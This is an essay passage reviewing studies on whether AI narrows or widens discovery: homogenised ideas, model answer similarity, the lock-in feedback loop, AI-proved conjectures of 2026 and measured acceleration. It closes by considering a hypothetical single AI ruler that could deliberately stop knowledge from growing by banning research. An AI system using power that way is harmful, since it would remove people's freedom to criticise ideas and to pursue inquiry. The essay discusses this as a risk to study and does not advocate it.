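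MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of a future by which gambles would be worth taking. If a coin toss between an ideal future and extinction is better than a guaranteed pleasant future, the ideal future is more than twice as good as the pleasant one. They admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, because it implies that we should prefer a 60% chance of the ideal future and a 40% chance of extinction to many worlds that seem wonderful.

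Most people would surely refuse that gamble. Those who accept it often think that value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Other moral views hold that there is a limit to how good the future can be, which makes size less important. The essay argues that most of these views are demanding too. On one it describes, a future that spends one part in 10²² of its resources on bad things is less than half as good as the best possible future. That standard seems hard to justify, but the worry about hidden flaws doesn't depend on it, because a world that mistreated most of its inhabitants would be a failure by ordinary standards.

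How much this matters compared with extinction depends on how good the surviving futures are likely to be. The essay gives an example with a 20% risk of extinction and surviving futures that achieve, on average, a tenth of their potential. Removing the risk of extinction would then add 2% of the best possible value, while making every surviving future ideal would add 72%, or 36 times as much. If surviving futures achieved 80% of their potential instead, either change would add 16%.

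## Studies of whether AI narrows or widens discovery

A ruler could stop the growth of knowledge on purpose, but AI might also narrow what people study and believe without anybody intending it. Researchers have begun to measure whether this is already happening. A field can narrow and still progress. If every chemist worked on batteries, batteries would probably improve quickly. The danger is that nobody would be working on whatever was going to matter after batteries.

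### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study. Its updated version covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and counted about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total.

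Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. AI users who went on to lead a project did so after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 for the others. Part of this advantage may be due to selection, since ambitious scientists probably try new tools first. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

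To measure breadth, they turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together, and measured the diameter of the region that a sample of papers covers. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

The study compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it, so it doesn't show that AI has made science as a whole about 5% narrower, though the paper's abstract suggests this. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so the rest of science could be as broad as ever. The diameter of a sample also doesn't account for how much people publish. Scientists who write three times as many papers might cover more ground in total, even if any thousand of their papers cover less.

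The study is more useful for explaining why AI papers cluster. The amount of available data affected how much AI research a topic attracted, while the topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had little effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that the clearest AI breakthroughs come in fields that already had good data. Questions about how natural phenomena began, for which data are scarce, may therefore get less attention.

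Papers that cite the same AI paper cite each other 22% less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds", in which many teams work around one popular result without building on each other, and sometimes repeat each other's work. AI teams are also smaller, averaging 2.0 junior scientists compared with 2.9 on non-AI teams. If that continues, fewer people will learn how to choose a research question by working with someone good at it.

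Most of these papers predate chatbots, and the results for the period since 2023 are preliminary. The study also omits mathematics and computer science, where AI made its most famous discoveries of 2026.

### Stories and chatbot answers

Experiments can establish cause and effect more firmly. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them, chosen at random, get ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories with AI help more creative and better written, especially when the writer was not very creative to begin with. But those stories were also more like one another, so the group lost some variety, as the scientists did.

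Later experiments conflict on whether AI reduces the variety of ideas. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT had more similar ideas than people who used a different creativity aid. By contrast, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025), which had more than 800 participants, found that people who saw many AI-generated examples before brainstorming produced a more varied collection of ideas, although the individual ideas were no more creative. The effect seems to depend on the task and on how people come across the AI's suggestions.

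If people take ideas from AI, it matters how varied those ideas are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They scored how close pairs of answers were in meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Asked to advertise a phone case, a Chinese model and an American one both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from the same company wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

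The study did not measure how similar people's answers would be, so these scores are hard to interpret. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but answers to the same request will share more words, as any two advertisements for a phone case would. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tried a fairer comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so answering the same request explains only some of the similarity.

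The two groups also disagree about how models respond when asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters of answers, in which time was a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant image and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%. This corrects the original description, but so much repetition is hardly reassuring. However, answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people compared time to a river long before computers existed.

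Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so users can get more variety than the models produce by default.

### The loop between users and models

Models learn from what people write, and people learn from models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could leave a whole population permanently convinced of something false.

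Suppose Anna tells a chatbot that a certain diet works, and its developer later trains it on conversations like hers. When she then asks about the diet, the chatbot recommends it, and she takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly repeats her own opinion. She becomes more confident, the next version learns from that confidence, and so on.

In their mathematical model, many users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. The users make their own observations, which contain random errors, but they also consult the AI. The group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer if

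nab > 1

Here n is the number of users, a is the weight the AI gives each user's opinion, and b is the weight each user gives the AI's opinion. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full. If n × a × b is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth.

Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, because with 100 users both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. But it is much harder to meet if the AI gives each user less weight as the number of users grows. If the AI gave each of a million users a weight of one millionth, and each user gave the AI a weight of 0.5, nab would be only 0.5. The model also assumes that users never realise the AI is echoing users' views.

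The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model. Each copy played a person with an opinion on a controversial subject, such as population decline. In every round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four subjects, the group ended up close to one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts from outside.

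Their third test used 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in what users wrote:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 users | Variety fell |
| Trend among GPT-3.5 users | Variety rose |
| Three dates on which a new model version replaced an old one | The trend turned downwards each time |
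| The most active 1% of users, followed individually | All six measures fell after updates, but only two clearly enough to rule out chance |

The hypothesis predicts the downturns after updates, but Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused them. People's reasons for using ChatGPT may have changed during the year, and less variety in conversations doesn't necessarily mean less variety in beliefs. For example, someone who has decided how to vote may stop asking about politics.

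### The discoveries of 2026

In 2026, AI also began to solve famous problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported solutions that would have cost about $2,000 in total at the company's ordinary prices. The problems came from fields as different as cryptography, geometry and group theory, and hardly any human mathematician could do original work in all of them.

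On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

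The best-known result in the release is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns huge sets of equations such as x − y = 3, in which the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Under the conjecture, finding values that satisfy just 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. A fast method for finding such values would also solve thousands of other problems that most experts believe have no fast solution.

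Attempts to prove the conjecture relied on codes, which store information with so much repetition that a reader can detect errors by checking a few places. People had got stuck with both of the standard codes, and the AI invented another. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, regards the new code as the proof's main innovation. She told her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the write-up read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse*.

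Other old questions fell soon afterwards:

- *Prime numbers.* In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about a function that is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised version, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.
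- *Permanents.* In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released its own later the same day, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.
- *Quantum computing.* Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a problem in 2009 whose solution would rule out one kind of quantum speed-up. The startup Physical Superintelligence solved it with an internal Claude model, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*.
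- *Logic puzzles.* According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle, called 3SAT, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In late October an OpenAI model refuted this by finding a method whose time grows slightly more slowly, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*.

These results are consistent with the finding that AI papers cluster around data-rich topics. A mathematical problem needs no data, and a computer can easily check a proof, but a biologist with 4,000 AI-generated hypotheses would have to test them in a laboratory.

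### Whether discoveries come faster

A few spectacular results could occur even if the overall rate of discovery had not changed. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR's Cunningham and Rush collected public records of discoveries in three areas and looked for a change around the start of 2026.

The clearest change was in the discovery of security flaws in software:

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, up to the date given | 2026 pace relative to 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws credited to AI |
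|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | at least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The shares in the bottom rows may be low because people don't always mention AI, or because fear of AI-equipped attackers made everybody search harder. The number of flaws that attackers used grew much more slowly. Finding a flaw is also a narrow kind of discovery, since it reveals a mistake in something that already exists.

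Cunningham and Rush thought an acceleration in mathematics was likely but hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers posted to the main preprint website rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. But AI makes papers easier to write, and a paper isn't necessarily a discovery. By August, AI had helped to solve only three problems from well-known lists of open problems, one of them partially.

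The researchers found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of the gain came from AI. This surprised the researchers, because AI companies often announce improvements of this kind. One possible explanation is that companies keep their best methods secret, which would also fit METR's later estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

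Events have already overtaken one of the seven. The matrix multiplication exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. The school method has an exponent of 3, so doubling the width of the tables takes eight times as much work. By 2024 the best known value was 2.3713, and six improvements since 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. In October an OpenAI model lowered it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large as those six combined. In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the true value, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Doubling the width of very large tables therefore takes about 4.8 times as much work.

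That graph will stay flat forever because the question is settled. A record of discoveries can stop growing because people have found everything it counts, so a flat line is poor evidence of stagnation unless there was something left to find.

The Riemann hypothesis was on three of the lists that Cunningham and Rush examined, so one proof in November changed all three. The lists are too short to give a reliable rate. The other six measures of algorithms haven't had a comparable update. They concern practical programs, which matter more to most people than a theorem about very large tables.

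### Who asks the questions

All the famous results answered questions that people had asked, in Riemann's case 167 years ago. AI also invented new concepts in answering them. In a talk abstract that Aaronson posted on his blog, Moshkovitz described the new code in the Unique Games proof as "Hadamard with a noise test", after one of the two older codes, and identified other parts of the proof that are interesting in their own right. There is much less public evidence of an AI asking a question that mathematicians then found worth pursuing.

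This may be because nobody asked it to. OpenAI gave its model a list of problems, and companies have good reasons to prefer famous ones. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would obviously matter, while the value of a new question may not be clear for years. Khot's conjecture became important largely because other people discovered how much would follow from it. If an AI had asked an equally good question in October, we probably wouldn't know yet.

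People can also contribute more or less than it appears. For an earlier result on the Riemann hypothesis, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. Cunningham and Rush warn that such simple prompts can hide the expertise that went into training the model, choosing the problem and checking the answer.

If AI answers questions much faster than people ask them, good questions could run short. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of about 100 open problems, and people solved just under two of them a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the 88 or so that remained would have lasted nearly half a century, compared with about five years at ten times the rate. In August another mathematician, Bartosz Naskręcki, expected AI to solve 99% of all current questions by the end of 2026, with people understanding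 few of the answers. His forecast now looks far too optimistic, given that OpenAI's model made progress on only 9% of the problems it tried.

Aaronson's point about understanding is better. He wonders when, if ever, people will have time to digest all the new results. Moshkovitz spent weeks on the Unique Games proof with Khot, other experts and a newer AI model, and her three-hour lecture still didn't reach the last part of the argument. Mathematicians usually find new questions by understanding old answers, so people who can't keep up may gradually lose the ability to choose what AI should work on. AI could also help with this by writing clearer explanations. Four people had already written a good explanation of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof when the startup announced it.

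At present, people choose most of the problems, AI finds many of the proofs, software checks some of them, and people work out what the proofs mean. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes the mathematicians who advise OpenAI as calling the October results "the beginning, not the completion". But competition with machines already affects how people work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that when three computer scientists heard rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, they hurried to publish an important result of their own first.

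### From competing models to a single ruler

The argument that AI could cause stagnation is about a single ruler that nobody can replace, but all these studies were done in a world where people can switch to another model, ask the same model for something unusual, or ignore AI altogether.

Competition probably protects variety, though less than you would expect from the number of models. The formula from *The Lock-in Hypothesis* gives a rough estimate. If 100 people use one AI and all the weights are 0.2, nab is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, and the group becomes certain of something false. If the same people divide equally among five AIs that learn only from their own users, nab is 0.8 for each, and every group finds the truth. But the protection disappears if the five AIs learn from each other's output. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data as one possible reason models from rival companies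 give such similar answers.

Competition can also reduce variety. Scientists who use AI on data-rich topics get more citations and lead projects sooner, so they have a reason to crowd into those topics even if science would benefit from their spreading out. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI both worked on Valiant's conjecture and published on the same day. A single ruler wouldn't need to compete for citations or fame, and could assign some of its researchers to neglected questions. Whether it did so would depend on its goals, which studies of today's users can't reveal.

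The discoveries of 2026 make it less likely that knowledge will stop growing because machines can only rearrange what people already know. They provide little evidence about a ruler that could make discoveries but had decided not to. In Deutsch's account of static societies, the most important factor is whether people are free to criticise established ideas, and none of these studies measured that. If AI is narrowing science today, a government or charity can fund research on neglected topics, but under a ruler that had banned that research, a scientist would have no other funder to ask.
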